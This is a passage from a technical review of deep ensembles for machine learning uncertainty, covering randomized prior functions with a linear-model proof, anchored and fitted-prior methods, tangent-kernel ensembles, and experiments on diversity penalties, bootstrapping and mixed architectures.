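A harder test used handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for an image unlike the training data than for an ambiguous digit. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.962 without repulsion, 0.954 with repulsion on the training images and 0.995 with repulsion on a related set of handwritten characters. An ensemble of five full networks reached 0.939. A single-network method that measures how dense the training data are around an input in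 feature space reached 0.9996. On CIFAR-100, however, the single-network method separated house numbers from familiar photographs with an AUROC of only 0.71.

A more recent method again varies the weights between members, but only some of them. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) shares every convolution or attention weight among the members. Each member has its own output layer and its own scaling factors, between 0 and 1, that determine how much it uses each shared feature. A term added to the loss falls when one member uses a feature much more than the others do. When a temperature setting is low, each feature tends to be used mainly by one member, but the term no longer encourages this specialisation when the temperature is high.

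Across a range of temperatures, the similarity of the members' scaling factors correlated with the diversity term of their predictions at about 0.85 in absolute value. Full-network repulsion lacks this link between weights and functions. The link probably arises because the members share the same features in the same order, so they cannot move apart merely by reordering them. In a temperature sweep on CIFAR-100, an intermediate level of diversity gave the best results, as the coupled terms in the decomposition would suggest. Şuteu and Şerban report accuracy that matches or exceeds that of deep ensembles with far fewer parameters, and calibration that holds up on corrupted images, but weaker detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

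## Theory of random prior functions

Repulsion between outputs acts only on the inputs in a chosen batch, whereas random prior functions don't require choosing inputs. Each ensemble member adds the output of a fixed, untrained random network to the output of its trained network. The fixed network differs between members and gives an output for every input, so members can disagree even on inputs that nobody thought to include in a batch.

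### Why members can agree far from the data

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small regression. Eleven training points are spaced evenly between −1 and 1, with a target of 0 at the first ten and a positive target at the last. The small networks in a plain ensemble fitted the points exactly and made almost the same predictions everywhere, even far outside the range of the data.

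Bootstrapping, which resamples the data for each member, solved half of the problem. Some members saw the positive point more often than others, so their predictions spread out to the right of the data. To the left, every target was 0 in every resample, so the members all predicted 0 however far the input lay from the data.

Osband and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. If every reward so far has been zero, all members of the ensemble may predict zero for every action, and the agent has no reason to try anything new. Their agreement would also be misleading if it were taken as a sign that a prediction is safe. Disagreement in such cases has to come from something other than the data, and in Bayesian inference it comes from the prior.

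### The algorithm

The method needs a dataset, a loss, a network design, a way of perturbing the data and a distribution from which to draw random functions. It builds each member k in five steps:

1. Initialise a trainable network f with random weights, as usual.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data, either by adding random noise to the targets or by resampling the observations.
3. Draw a prior function pₖ, for example a second network with random weights, and freeze it.
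4. Train f so that the sum f + pₖ fits the perturbed data. Only the weights of f change.
5. Keep the whole sum f + pₖ as the member.

Suppose the target at some training input is 1, and ignore the perturbation. If one member's prior function gives 0.7 there, its trainable network has to output 0.3. If another's gives −0.4, its trainable network has to output 1.4. Both sums equal 1, so the members agree. Far from the data there is no target to fit, so the difference between the prior functions can remain in the members' predictions.

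The perturbation serves a different purpose, which is to represent the uncertainty that a few noisy measurements leave even at the measured inputs. Members that all fit the same values would not show this uncertainty.

### Why it is exact for linear models

Osband and colleagues prove that each ensemble member is an independent random draw from the exact Bayesian posterior when the model is linear, the noise and prior are normally distributed, and training also penalises large weights. They only sketch the proof, but it is short.

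Let the model predict x·w, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and let the noise in the targets have variance σ². Before any data arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Stack the observed inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. The textbook posterior is normal, with

covariance C = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹ and mean m = CXᵀy/σ²

where I is the identity matrix. The first term in the bracket is the information from the data, and the second is the information from the prior.

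Now build a member. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to every target, which gives ỹ, and draw a vector of weights a from the prior. Then find the weights w that minimise

Σ(ỹᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w − a‖²

The sum measures the fit to the noisy data, and the other term pulls w toward the random draw a. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

(XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)w = Xᵀỹ + (σ²/τ²)a

Dividing by σ² turns the matrix on the left into C⁻¹, and therefore

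w = C(Xᵀỹ/σ² + a/τ²)

Both ỹ and a are normal and w is a linear function of them, so w is normal too. Its mean and covariance therefore determine its distribution.

- Mean: ỹ averages to y and a averages to 0, so w averages to CXᵀy/σ², which is m.
- Covariance: Xᵀỹ/σ² has covariance XᵀX/σ², and a/τ² has covariance I/τ². The two are independent, so their covariances add up to C⁻¹. Multiplying by C on both sides gives CC⁻¹C = C.

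So w has exactly the posterior distribution. We can turn a into a prior function by writing w = a + u, where u is the trained part. The prediction is then x·a + x·u, a fixed random function plus a trained one. The term that keeps w close to a becomes (σ²/τ²)‖u‖², an ordinary penalty on large weights in u.

Independent exact draws from the posterior have an advantage over repulsion in small ensembles. The two repelling members in the earlier example could show at most about half of the posterior's spread. With exact draws, the sample variance (the sum of squared deviations divided by M − 1) is correct on average even for M = 2. But it is noisy. For a normal posterior, its standard error is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance, or 71% of it with five members and 32% with twenty.

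### A worked example

Take a single observation, y = 1 at x = (1, 0), with a noise variance and a prior variance of 1. The observation involves only the first weight. A member minimises

(ỹ − w₁)² + (w₁ − a₁)² + (w₂ − a₂)²

and the solution is w₁ = (ỹ + a₁)/2 and w₂ = a₂.

Suppose a member draws ỹ = 1.6 and a = (−0.4, 0.9). Its prior function gives −0.4 at the observed input, 2.0 below the noisy target. Because of the penalty on the trained part's weights, the trained part closes only half of that gap, so the member ends with weights (0.6, 0.9).

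Across many ensemble members, w₁ has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and w₂ has variance 1. These match the exact posterior variances, since C⁻¹ is 1 + 1 = 2 in the first direction and 0 + 1 = 1 in the second. The table shows what happens without one or both sources of randomness.

| Target and pull | Variance of w₁ (observed direction) | Variance of w₂ (unobserved direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy target, pull toward a random draw | 0.5 | 1 |
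| Noisy target, pull toward zero | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exact target, pull toward a random draw | 0.25 | 1 |
| Exact target, pull toward zero | 0 | 0 |

Members that see noisy data but are all pulled toward zero behave like the bootstrap on the left side of the regression above. At x = (0, 3) the posterior variance of the prediction is 9, yet these members all predict exactly 0.

With enough members, all four ensembles have the same average weights, (0.5, 0), so in this model random priors improve the estimate of uncertainty but not the averaged prediction. In a small ensemble they make the average slightly worse, because the mean of w₂ over five members has variance 0.2, while members pulled toward zero all have w₂ = 0, the best guess.

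### Why the guarantee does not extend to deep networks

The proof requires w to be a linear function of the noise and the random draw, so that w is normally distributed when they are. The weights of a trained deep network depend on the data in a much more complicated way, and also on their initial values.

The proof also assumes that adding the outputs of two models gives the same result as using one model with their summed weights. This is generally false for networks. For example, given an input of 1, a ReLU unit with a prior weight of −1 outputs 0 and one with a trained weight of 2 outputs 2, so their outputs sum to 2. A single unit with the summed weight of 1 outputs 1. Adding a random function and pulling weights toward a random draw are therefore different methods in a network, although they are equivalent in a linear model.

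Osband and colleagues found that adding a random prior function worked much better in deep reinforcement learning than penalizing weights for moving away from their initial values. They suggest that the penalty controls a network's outputs poorly because the network has so many weights. Separating the prior from the initial weights may also help, because initial weights have to be good starting points for training too.

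Extrapolation poses another difficulty. At the training inputs, the trainable network learns the target minus pₖ, but its output elsewhere depends on how it generalises. If pₖ is so simple that the network can recover the whole function from its values at the training inputs, the network will cancel pₖ everywhere, and the disagreement disappears again. For example, a trainable network that extrapolates in straight lines would completely cancel a straight-line prior function. A useful prior function therefore has to vary in ways that the training inputs do not determine. Osband and colleagues leave open which functions are best.

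They reasonably call the linear result a "sanity check". A method that failed on linear models would be hard to trust on networks, but passing doesn't show that a deep ensemble's disagreement has the right size. The disagreement also has to stay accurate as data accumulate. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, used estimates of this kind to choose which examples to label next, and found that they were often difficult to keep accurate as more labels came in.

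### The prior scale

The prior scale multiplies the random function. In the linear model it is τ, the standard deviation of the prior weights. If the noise variance is 1 and there is one observation, the posterior variance is τ²/(1 + τ²) in the observed direction and τ² in the unobserved one, which is larger by a factor of 1 + τ².

With τ = 3, the variance is 0.9 in the direction with data and 9 in the direction without, so disagreement is ten times larger where there are no data. With τ = 0.1, the variances are 0.0099 and 0.01, which are too close for disagreement to reveal where data are missing. More observations widen the gap: n observations at the same input raise the ratio of the two variances to 1 + nτ².

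The data provide little information about the right scale. An observation at (1, 0) is equally compatible with a second weight near 0.1 and one near 3. Data can inform τ only if one assumes that observed and unobserved directions share a scale. Otherwise, the user has to choose the scale based on prior belief or tune it on some other task.

In a deep network, a large prior scale also makes training harder, because the trainable network has to cancel a larger function. When Osband and colleagues tuned the scale in reinforcement learning, agents with a small scale stopped exploring too early, while the effect of a large-scale prior took longer to train away.

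### Anchored weights

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, keep the pull on the weights. Their anchored ensemble draws one set of weights per member from the prior, the anchor, and trains the member with a penalty on its distance from that anchor. The targets stay as they are. For regression, the loss is

(1/N) × [Σ(yᵢ − prediction for xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w − anchor‖²]

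where N is the number of observations. Without noise on the targets, the worked example gives variances of 0.25 and 1, as in the third row of the table. The unobserved direction is right and the observed one is half of what it should be.

Pearce and colleagues show that drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct this. In the example, an anchor variance of 2 for the first weight gives 2/4 = 0.5. But the correct variance depends on how tightly the data constrain each weight, which nobody knows in advance for a network. The practical version therefore draws anchors from the prior and leaves the error uncorrected.

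With a prior variance of 1 for every weight, the anchored ensemble's variance along each main axis of the posterior is the square of the true variance. A true variance of 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. The method is exact only where the true variance is 0 or 1, because squaring leaves only those values unchanged.

The variance is 1 for weights that the data do not constrain but that affect new predictions, and 0 for combinations of weights that the data determine completely. For example, if two weights act only through their sum, very precise data determine the sum but leave the difference as free as it was under the prior. Pearce and colleagues argue that both situations occur to some extent in neural networks, and that this explains why their ensembles' predictions looked similar to those of exact methods on small problems.

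All of this assumes that the likelihood is normal as a function of the weights. One of the two defences given for this is that other approximate Bayesian methods assume it too. That shows the assumption is common, but it fails when a network's likelihood has many separate peaks, which can happen.

### Fitted prior networks

If the trainable network only has to cancel a random function, one can measure directly how well it does so. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020), Ciosek and colleagues draw a random network, freeze it and train a second network to reproduce its outputs at the training inputs. The uncertainty estimate at a new input is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over several pairs. A separate model makes the predictions.

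The method does not use the training labels. In linear regression with known noise, the uncertainty does not depend on the labels, because the posterior covariance C above contains the inputs X but not the targets y.

The paper proves that these estimates never fall below the uncertainty of a corresponding Bayesian method, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate. For data without noise, the estimate errs upward because a trained network cannot predict a function drawn from the prior better, on average, than the posterior mean does. Given the function's values at the training inputs, the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any guess at the function's value at a new input. That error equals the posterior variance, so the network's expected squared error is at least as large as the posterior variance.

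In the two-weight example without noise, the second network can learn a₁ exactly but has no information about a₂. If its second weight stays at 0, the average squared error at (0, 1) is 1, which is the posterior variance. If that weight keeps a random initial value with variance 0.25, the average squared error is 1.25, which overstates the uncertainty. The guarantee is for an average over random functions, so an estimate from a few pairs can be too low by chance. The guarantee also assumes the prior is correct, so the estimate can be too low if the true function varies more than the random networks do.

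### Wide networks and the tangent kernel

When its layers are infinitely wide, under a suitable scaling, a deep network behaves like a linear model, because each weight moves so little in training that the output changes linearly with the weights. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this limit to work out which distribution the members of a trained ensemble are sampled from. In general, the members are not samples from any posterior, with or without the random priors of Osband and colleagues, because two kernels do not match.

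One kernel, K(x, x′), is the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at two inputs, over random initialisations. The other, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other. Take a single training input x₁ with target y₁, and let f₀ be the network's function before training. After training to convergence with squared error, the network computes

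f(x) = f₀(x) + [Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)] × (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

Training corrects the error at x₁ and changes the predictions at other inputs in proportion to Θ. The initial function f₀ remains part of the trained function, so it already acts as a kind of random prior function.

f is a posterior sample only if the covariance of f₀ is proportional to the tangent kernel Θ, which spreads the corrections, but the covariance of f₀ is K. Θ is the sum of K, which comes from the final layer, and a term from all earlier layers. The initial function lacks the variance corresponding to this second term. At an input x so unlike x₁ that Θ(x, x₁) is zero, the members' variance is K(x, x), while the posterior with Θ as its prior covariance has variance Θ(x, x). If these are 1 and 3, the ensemble's variance is a third of the posterior's.

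He et al. add the missing part as a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K. For each member, they draw a second set of initial weights, set those of the final layer to zero, and take the dot product of the result with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialisation. They add this function to the network's output before and during training, which takes little extra computation. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is then an exact posterior sample.

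He and colleagues also prove that, in this limit, the corrected ensemble's variance at every input is at least as large as that of a deep ensemble when the data are noiseless, and at least as large as that of an ensemble with ordinary random priors when the data are noisy. As in the two-weight example, the correction doesn't change the average prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. They point out that one can't say in general when the extra variance is an advantage.

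On a small problem, real networks came close to the theory. With twenty training points in two clusters and hidden layers of 512 units, the corrected ensemble reproduced the exact variance, and both alternatives were too confident away from the data. But the limit leaves out an important effect, because in networks of ordinary width the features change during training and Θ changes with them. The theory also covers only squared error, so for classification He and colleagues train on class labels as if they were numbers. They then have to tune the scale of those labels relative to the random function, which can trade performance on familiar inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones.

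### Epistemic neural networks

All of these methods multiply the cost of training by the number of members. Epistemic neural networks, which Osband and others developed later, replace separate members with a random input. Nair, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *E-PINNs*, apply the idea to networks that solve differential equations. Their prediction for an input x is

base network(x) + learned part(x, z) + α × prior part(x, z)

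where z is a random index that the user draws from a fixed distribution. The prior part is a small network with frozen random weights, α is the prior scale, and the learned part is another small network. Both small networks also receive features from the base network. Each value of z gives a different prediction function, so drawing a hundred values is like having a hundred members. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z only selects one of M separate networks.

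Training can make the learned part cancel the prior part's variation at inputs with data, but some of that variation remains elsewhere. A user can add the two small networks to a trained base network without retraining it. Nair and colleagues report that the resulting intervals covered the true solutions about as often as those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and took less computation.

The "members" share one base network and one set of small networks, so they are not independent draws, and the linear lemma doesn't apply to them directly. Nair and colleagues set the prior scale α to 1 for simplicity, so their work doesn't settle what the right scale is.

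### When disagreement reflects the training procedure

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves two results about ensembles that lack a proper prior, each for a different kind of training. In both, the true epistemic uncertainty does not determine how much the ensemble members disagree.

The first result concerns networks trained on many datasets, such as prior-fitted and in-context predictors. Each network takes a whole dataset and a new query as input and learns to predict the query's label. In Young's example, there are two regions, and each dataset has its own hidden coin flip. All observations come from region 0, where labels are random and unrelated to the coin. The query lies in region 1, where the label matches the coin 90% of the time.

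The observations contain no information about the coin, so the best prediction is 50%. Every member of a well-trained ensemble learns to predict this, so their disagreement is zero. If the members were drawn from the true posterior, each would instead predict 10% or 90%, depending on the coin result it represents, and the entropy difference would be 0.53 bits (0.368 nats). In Young's test with ensembles of eight networks, the measured difference fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

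More data from region 0 would never reduce this uncertainty, but labels from region 1 would. Young therefore objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can remove, unless the definition specifies where the data come from.

The collapse theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best prediction, and it is the only minimiser of the expected loss.
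- Training reaches that minimiser from any random start as resources grow.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all members are identical.

The second result is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, which trains on one dataset. It assumes a linear model with more weights than observations, targets without noise, and training by very small gradient steps until the fit is perfect. The initial weights are normal with standard deviation α, here the initial scale. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover and leaves the rest at their initial values. The variance of the members' predictions at an input x is therefore

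α² × (squared length of the part of x that lies outside the directions of the data)

If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is the same expression with τ² in place of α², so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². With an initial scale of 0.1 and a true prior scale of 1, the variance is 100 times too small. In the two-weight example without noise, every member learns w₁ = 1, but w₂ keeps its initial variance of 0.01 when the posterior variance is 1. An initial scale of 10 would make the variance 100 times too large. Young checked the formula with 60 weights and 20 observations, and the measured variance typically differed from it by about 2%.

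The error in this case is only in scale. Both formulas contain the same squared length, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. It could therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well and still give useless error bars. In a real network, layers and features respond differently to the initial scale, so even the ranking may be wrong.

Young names an exception to the second result. The members are posterior samples if the initial weights come from the true prior and training is anchored to them, as in the lemma of Osband and colleagues. In the noiseless linear case, α = τ is enough. A random prior function achieves nearly the same without changing the initial weights. If its scale is 1 and the trainable part starts at scale 0.1 with no penalty, the variance in the unobserved direction is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, which is 1% above the correct value. The user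 still has to know that the prior scale should be 1.

Random priors offer no such protection against the collapse in the first result. In that setting, training includes the queries themselves, across many datasets, so a flexible enough network can learn to cancel its prior function at the inputs where disagreement would have been informative.

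## Experiments that vary the strength of a diversity penalty

The argument about ceilings predicts that penalties help small networks and hurt large ones. Abe and colleagues tested this by training 574 ensembles of image classifiers at many penalty strengths, some rewarding disagreement and others punishing it.

### Small and large networks under four penalties

The small networks were ResNet 8, which has eight layers, and LeNet, a design from the 1990s. The large ones included ResNet 18, VGG 11, WideResNet 28-10 and DenseNet, all standard image classifiers. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Each ensemble had four members, or three on ImageNet, and used one of the four penalties described earlier during training.

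The paper measures strength with a number γ, and negative values reward disagreement. For the diversity term, β = −γ, so γ = −0.9 is a diversity weight of 0.9. (The paper's general formula for the other three penalties has a minus sign that would reverse this meaning, and one figure caption also describes positive values as encouraging diversity. Both clash with the text, which treats negative values as encouragement throughout.)

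An ensemble counted as better or worse than independently trained ensembles if its accuracy differed from theirs by more than two standard errors. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles. It made 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles worse and did not significantly change another 29%. The table gives the counts for each penalty.

| Penalty | Small networks: better | Small networks: worse | Large networks: better | Large networks: worse |
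|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity term | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance of true-class probabilities | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| One-versus-rest Jensen–Shannon | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
| Uniform Jensen–Shannon | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

(A summary in the paper's appendix gives 66 of 85 small ensembles as improved. The counts per penalty add up to 63 of 86, which matches the 73%.)

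Abe and colleagues write that their main conclusions hold for every penalty. That is true of the large networks, but the one-versus-rest penalty hurt small networks about as often as it helped them.

Penalizing disagreement had nearly the opposite effect to rewarding it. It hurt 56% of 82 small-network ensembles, but left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles with similar or better accuracy. Abe and colleagues suggest that penalizing disagreement may reduce the variance of large networks, as making them larger still does, but they did not test this.

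The exact percentages deserve little weight, partly because they depend on which penalty strengths were tested. More extreme strengths would have produced more failures. The standard errors are also probably too small on CIFAR-10, where the baseline ensembles of four were drawn from only five trained networks, so any two ensembles shared at least three members. But standard errors that are too small should produce false gains about as often as false losses, and in the large networks losses outnumbered gains by about five to one.

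On ImageNet, Abe and colleagues had the resources for only a few runs, all with ResNet 18 and the diversity term. Independent training reached 71.49% accuracy. A diversity weight of 0.5 gave 71.10%, and a weight of 0.9 gave 70.16%. A weight of −0.1, which mildly penalizes disagreement, gave 71.37%. These figures have no error estimates, so the smallest of the differences could be due to chance.

On CIFAR-10 test images, stronger penalties increased the diversity term, which measures disagreement, in both small and large networks. In the large networks, the average member loss increased by more than the diversity term. Log loss, the Brier score and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) followed the same pattern as accuracy. So did accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs that resemble CIFAR-10.

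The pattern also appeared outside image recognition. On a table of forest-cover records, the diversity term at every strength helped the smallest plain network (two layers of 32 units) and hurt the largest (eight layers of 1,024 units). A network with eight layers of 512 units improved at moderate strengths, then got worse as the strength increased. Results for the second-smallest network were irregular.

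### Why confident classifiers lose

On ImageNet, an ensemble of ResNet 50 networks already gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9 on about 55% of the validation images, and about 95% of those choices were correct.

Suppose two members both assign 0.99 to the correct class, and greater diversity lowers one of these probabilities to 0.60. The average falls to 0.795, and the ensemble's log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23. The average member loss rises from 0.01 to 0.26, while the diversity term grows by only 0.03. The other member can do little to compensate, because its probability can rise by at most 0.01.

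The same amount of movement can help on an image that both members get wrong. If both assign 0.10 to the correct class and one moves up to 0.49, the average becomes 0.295 and the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.22. This drop of 1.08 is about five times the increase in the first case. If a penalty moved one member by this amount on every image, always raising the loss on easy images and always lowering it on errors, it would reduce the average loss once errors made up more than about 17% of the images. Small networks can make that many errors, but a good CIFAR-10 classifier makes far fewer.

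A diversity penalty could avoid disrupting correct predictions if it acted mainly on images the ensemble would otherwise misclassify. Abe and colleagues tested this by taking the test images on which penalised members disagreed and checking how an independently trained ensemble classified them. It classified most of them correctly, and the share of high-disagreement images it got right rose as the penalty grew stronger. The same happened with small networks, and they found a similar trend in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Small networks can still gain from the penalty because a larger share of their predictions are wrong or unsure.

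This explanation is incomplete, because the split in the example never lowers the training objective when the diversity weight is below 1. At β = 0.9, the objective is 0.01 when both members assign a probability of 0.99, and 0.26 − 0.9 × 0.03, or about 0.23, after one member's probability has dropped. The harm must therefore be indirect. A diversity weight of 0.9 leaves each member's own loss with only a tenth of its usual weight, so members probably learn less well and then differ on test images that independent training would have got right.

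The example also concerns log loss. With an average probability of 0.795, the ensemble still picks the correct class, so accuracy falls only when members' predictions move further than this or were less certain to begin with.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, found a similar divide between small and large networks but explained it differently. They compared independent training with training that minimises their PAC-Bayes bound, using four networks per ensemble and five runs per setting. Minimising the bound improved ensembles of a small network with 50 hidden units on wine-quality ratings, and ensembles of LeNet5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNet20, a larger network, it increased diversity only slightly, and the ensembles performed about as well as independently trained ones or worse.

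Their diversity term can never exceed the average member loss. When the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, that average is near zero on the training data, so the diversity term is too, and it barely influences training. This would mean the penalty has almost no effect in large networks, but Abe and colleagues found that it often did damage. Both can be true if the networks differ in how closely they fit their training data, since a penalty can only interfere while some training loss remains. Ortega and colleagues add that members can agree on all the training data and still differ on test data. Independent training already produces this kind of diversity.

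Some methods encourage diversity by training later members more heavily on the mistakes of earlier ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these methods have no mistakes to emphasize when the earlier members make none on the training data, and describes finding a general incentive for diversity as a problem that is still quite open.

### Exceptions that test the explanation

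If the ceiling on probabilities causes the harm, the harm should disappear without it. Abe and colleagues trained large networks to predict the class labels as numbers, using squared error. One member can then output 1.2 and another 0.8 for a target of 1, and the average is still exact. Rewarding disagreement improved 12 of 16 such ensembles over independent training, and stronger rewards gave larger improvements. The networks, WideResNet 28-10 and DenseNet 161, were among the largest in the study, so size alone does not determine whether a penalty hurts. However, the tasks were still image classification, not problems with naturally continuous targets.

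Label smoothing, a weaker test, replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, which discourages extreme confidence. With a smoothing level of 0.1, accuracy still fell as the reward for disagreement grew, but it fell less. This fits the explanation if the smoothed networks were still confident enough for the ceiling to matter. Abe and colleagues leave stronger smoothing to future work.

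### Penalties on noise images

All of these penalties acted on the training images. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) instead applied its penalty to images of pure random noise. For each noise image, the penalty pushes the members' vectors of raw class scores toward right angles with one another. On real images, the members are trained only to classify correctly, so the penalty does not directly reward disagreement about labelled photographs.

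The experiments used ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, with three runs per setting, and tested them on clean and heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They also included BatchEnsemble, a smaller design in which members share almost all their weights and differ only by small sets of multipliers. For comparison, another penalty was applied on the training images to make members differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

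| Ensemble and penalty | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, none | 93.6 | 54.3 | 0.023 | 0.170 |
| Deep ensemble, on noise images | 93.3 | 57.9 | 0.022 | 0.134 |
| Deep ensemble, on wrong classes | 93.3 | 54.9 | 0.032 | 0.126 |
| BatchEnsemble, none | 90.5 | 51.2 | 0.097 | 0.285 |
| BatchEnsemble, on noise images | 90.4 | 54.5 | 0.037 | 0.175 |
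| BatchEnsemble, on wrong classes | 90.6 | 51.7 | 0.032 | 0.171 |

The noise penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.6 percentage points in the deep ensemble, well beyond the variation between runs. It also improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against TinyImageNet photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.919, but for networks trained on CIFAR-10 it barely changed, from 0.980 to 0.982. None of the penalties on training images improved detection consistently.

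The calibration gains were largest where members shared weights, probably because those members had little diversity to begin with. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble members have nearly identical weights and predictions, whereas deep ensembles get much of their diversity from training each member independently. Even pushing the members' weights apart helped BatchEnsemble on corrupted images, though it did nothing for deep ensembles. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble members cannot easily change their weights without changing their function.

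It is less certain that diversity caused the gain in accuracy. The penalty also exposes the networks to noise images throughout training, and that exposure alone might make them more robust to corrupted images. Mehrtens and colleagues report no control in which members saw the noise images without a reward for disagreeing. In ensembles whose members share their lower layers, the noise penalty improved accuracy on corrupted images but raised the entropy of the averaged prediction only slightly. With TinyImageNet photographs in place of noise, these ensembles scored 52.0% on corrupted images, compared with 54.5% with noise and 52.3% with no penalty. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute the lower score with photographs to their limited supply, since the noise images are new at every step, but the result is also consistent with a benefit from the noise itself.

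These results conflict less with those of Abe and colleagues than the abstracts suggest. On clean images, every penalty that Mehrtens and colleagues applied to a deep ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 points. The gains came on badly corrupted images, which Abe and colleagues did not use to test their penalised ensembles. Their shifted test set, CIFAR-10.1, is much milder. Both studies are consistent with a small loss of accuracy on familiar images, and a penalty on unfamiliar inputs may make up for that loss when the images change a lot.

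In one comparison, Mehrtens and colleagues ran negative correlation learning at a weight of 0.00001, because any higher weight destabilised training. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the method performs at a useful strength.

### Resampled training data

Bootstrapping needs no penalty and works well for decision trees, but it made the original deep ensembles worse. Each member's training set is drawn with replacement, N examples from the N available, so the member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

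The missing data does not fully explain why bootstrapping fails to help. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and found that bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler baselines. Another plausible reason is that random initial weights already make the members differ, so resampling adds little that is useful. Nixon and colleagues also question how much randomising the data contributes to a network's uncertainty. Their experiments used fairly small ensembles and data with little noise. Resampling could matter more for noisy measurements, where a different sample would have given a noticeably different answer.

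Forcing diversity has a similar drawback in image generators. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) trained five diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on overlapping subsets of CIFAR-10. Combining them improved the images, but not enough to match a single model trained on all the data.

Resampling may still be useful for estimating uncertainty. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out that deep ensembles capture only the randomness of training, since all members see the same data, and miss the uncertainty that comes from having collected one dataset instead of another. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) divides the bootstrap's estimate into the same two parts, from resampling and from random seeds, and matches the deep ensemble to the random-seed part.

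Resampling can also produce more internal variety than a penalty does. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared ways to make five ensemble members represent a patient's history differently. The diversity gain over a single model was 0.082 with bootstrap resampling and 0.042 with independent seeds alone, and a penalty on agreement did not improve on the seeds. This score measures diversity in the members' internal representations, so it does not show that the forecasts or their error bars were better.

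### Mixed architectures and stronger members

Penalties and resampling both risk making ensemble members worse. Combining equally good networks with different architectures can avoid this risk. Abe and colleagues drew on 304 independently trained networks, covering 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They formed more than 1,400 mixed-architecture ensembles, each with four networks of similar performance, and compared them with single-architecture ensembles.

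At the same average member loss, ensembles that mixed architectures were generally slightly better than single-architecture ones. Using stronger members helped much more, even though stronger networks made more similar predictions. The best ensembles had the best members and very little diversity, on both ordinary and shifted test images. The advantage of mixing is harder to judge on ImageNet, where there were only three single-architecture ensembles. The comparison also does not hold compute fixed, and someone without enough compute for stronger networks may still benefit from mixing the ones available.

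In a more controlled experiment, Abe and colleagues varied the size of a single design, training ensembles of ResNets with between one sixteenth and four times the usual number of channels. The ensembles kept improving as their members grew. Diversity also rose at first, but beyond a certain size it fell, and all further improvement came from better members. For a simpler type of classifier on handwritten digits, diversity began to fall at the size where a member could just fit its training data perfectly. Random forests had no such turning point, and the most diverse forest was also the best.

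When members are about equally accurate, the differences between them matter more. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined forecasts of future events from several language models that scored nearly the same individually. Grok 4's errors were the least correlated with those of the other models. It ranked third on its own but was the hardest member of the best team to replace. This agrees with the advantage of mixing members when their losses are equal.

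Accuracy can also hide the effect of diversity. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) ran ten language models on science questions and cybersecurity investigations to find which measurements predict the gain from combining them. The raw correlation between models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in that gain. When adjusted for accuracy, the correlation explained 67% on one of the science benchmarks.

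### Later tests, and the limits of image benchmarks

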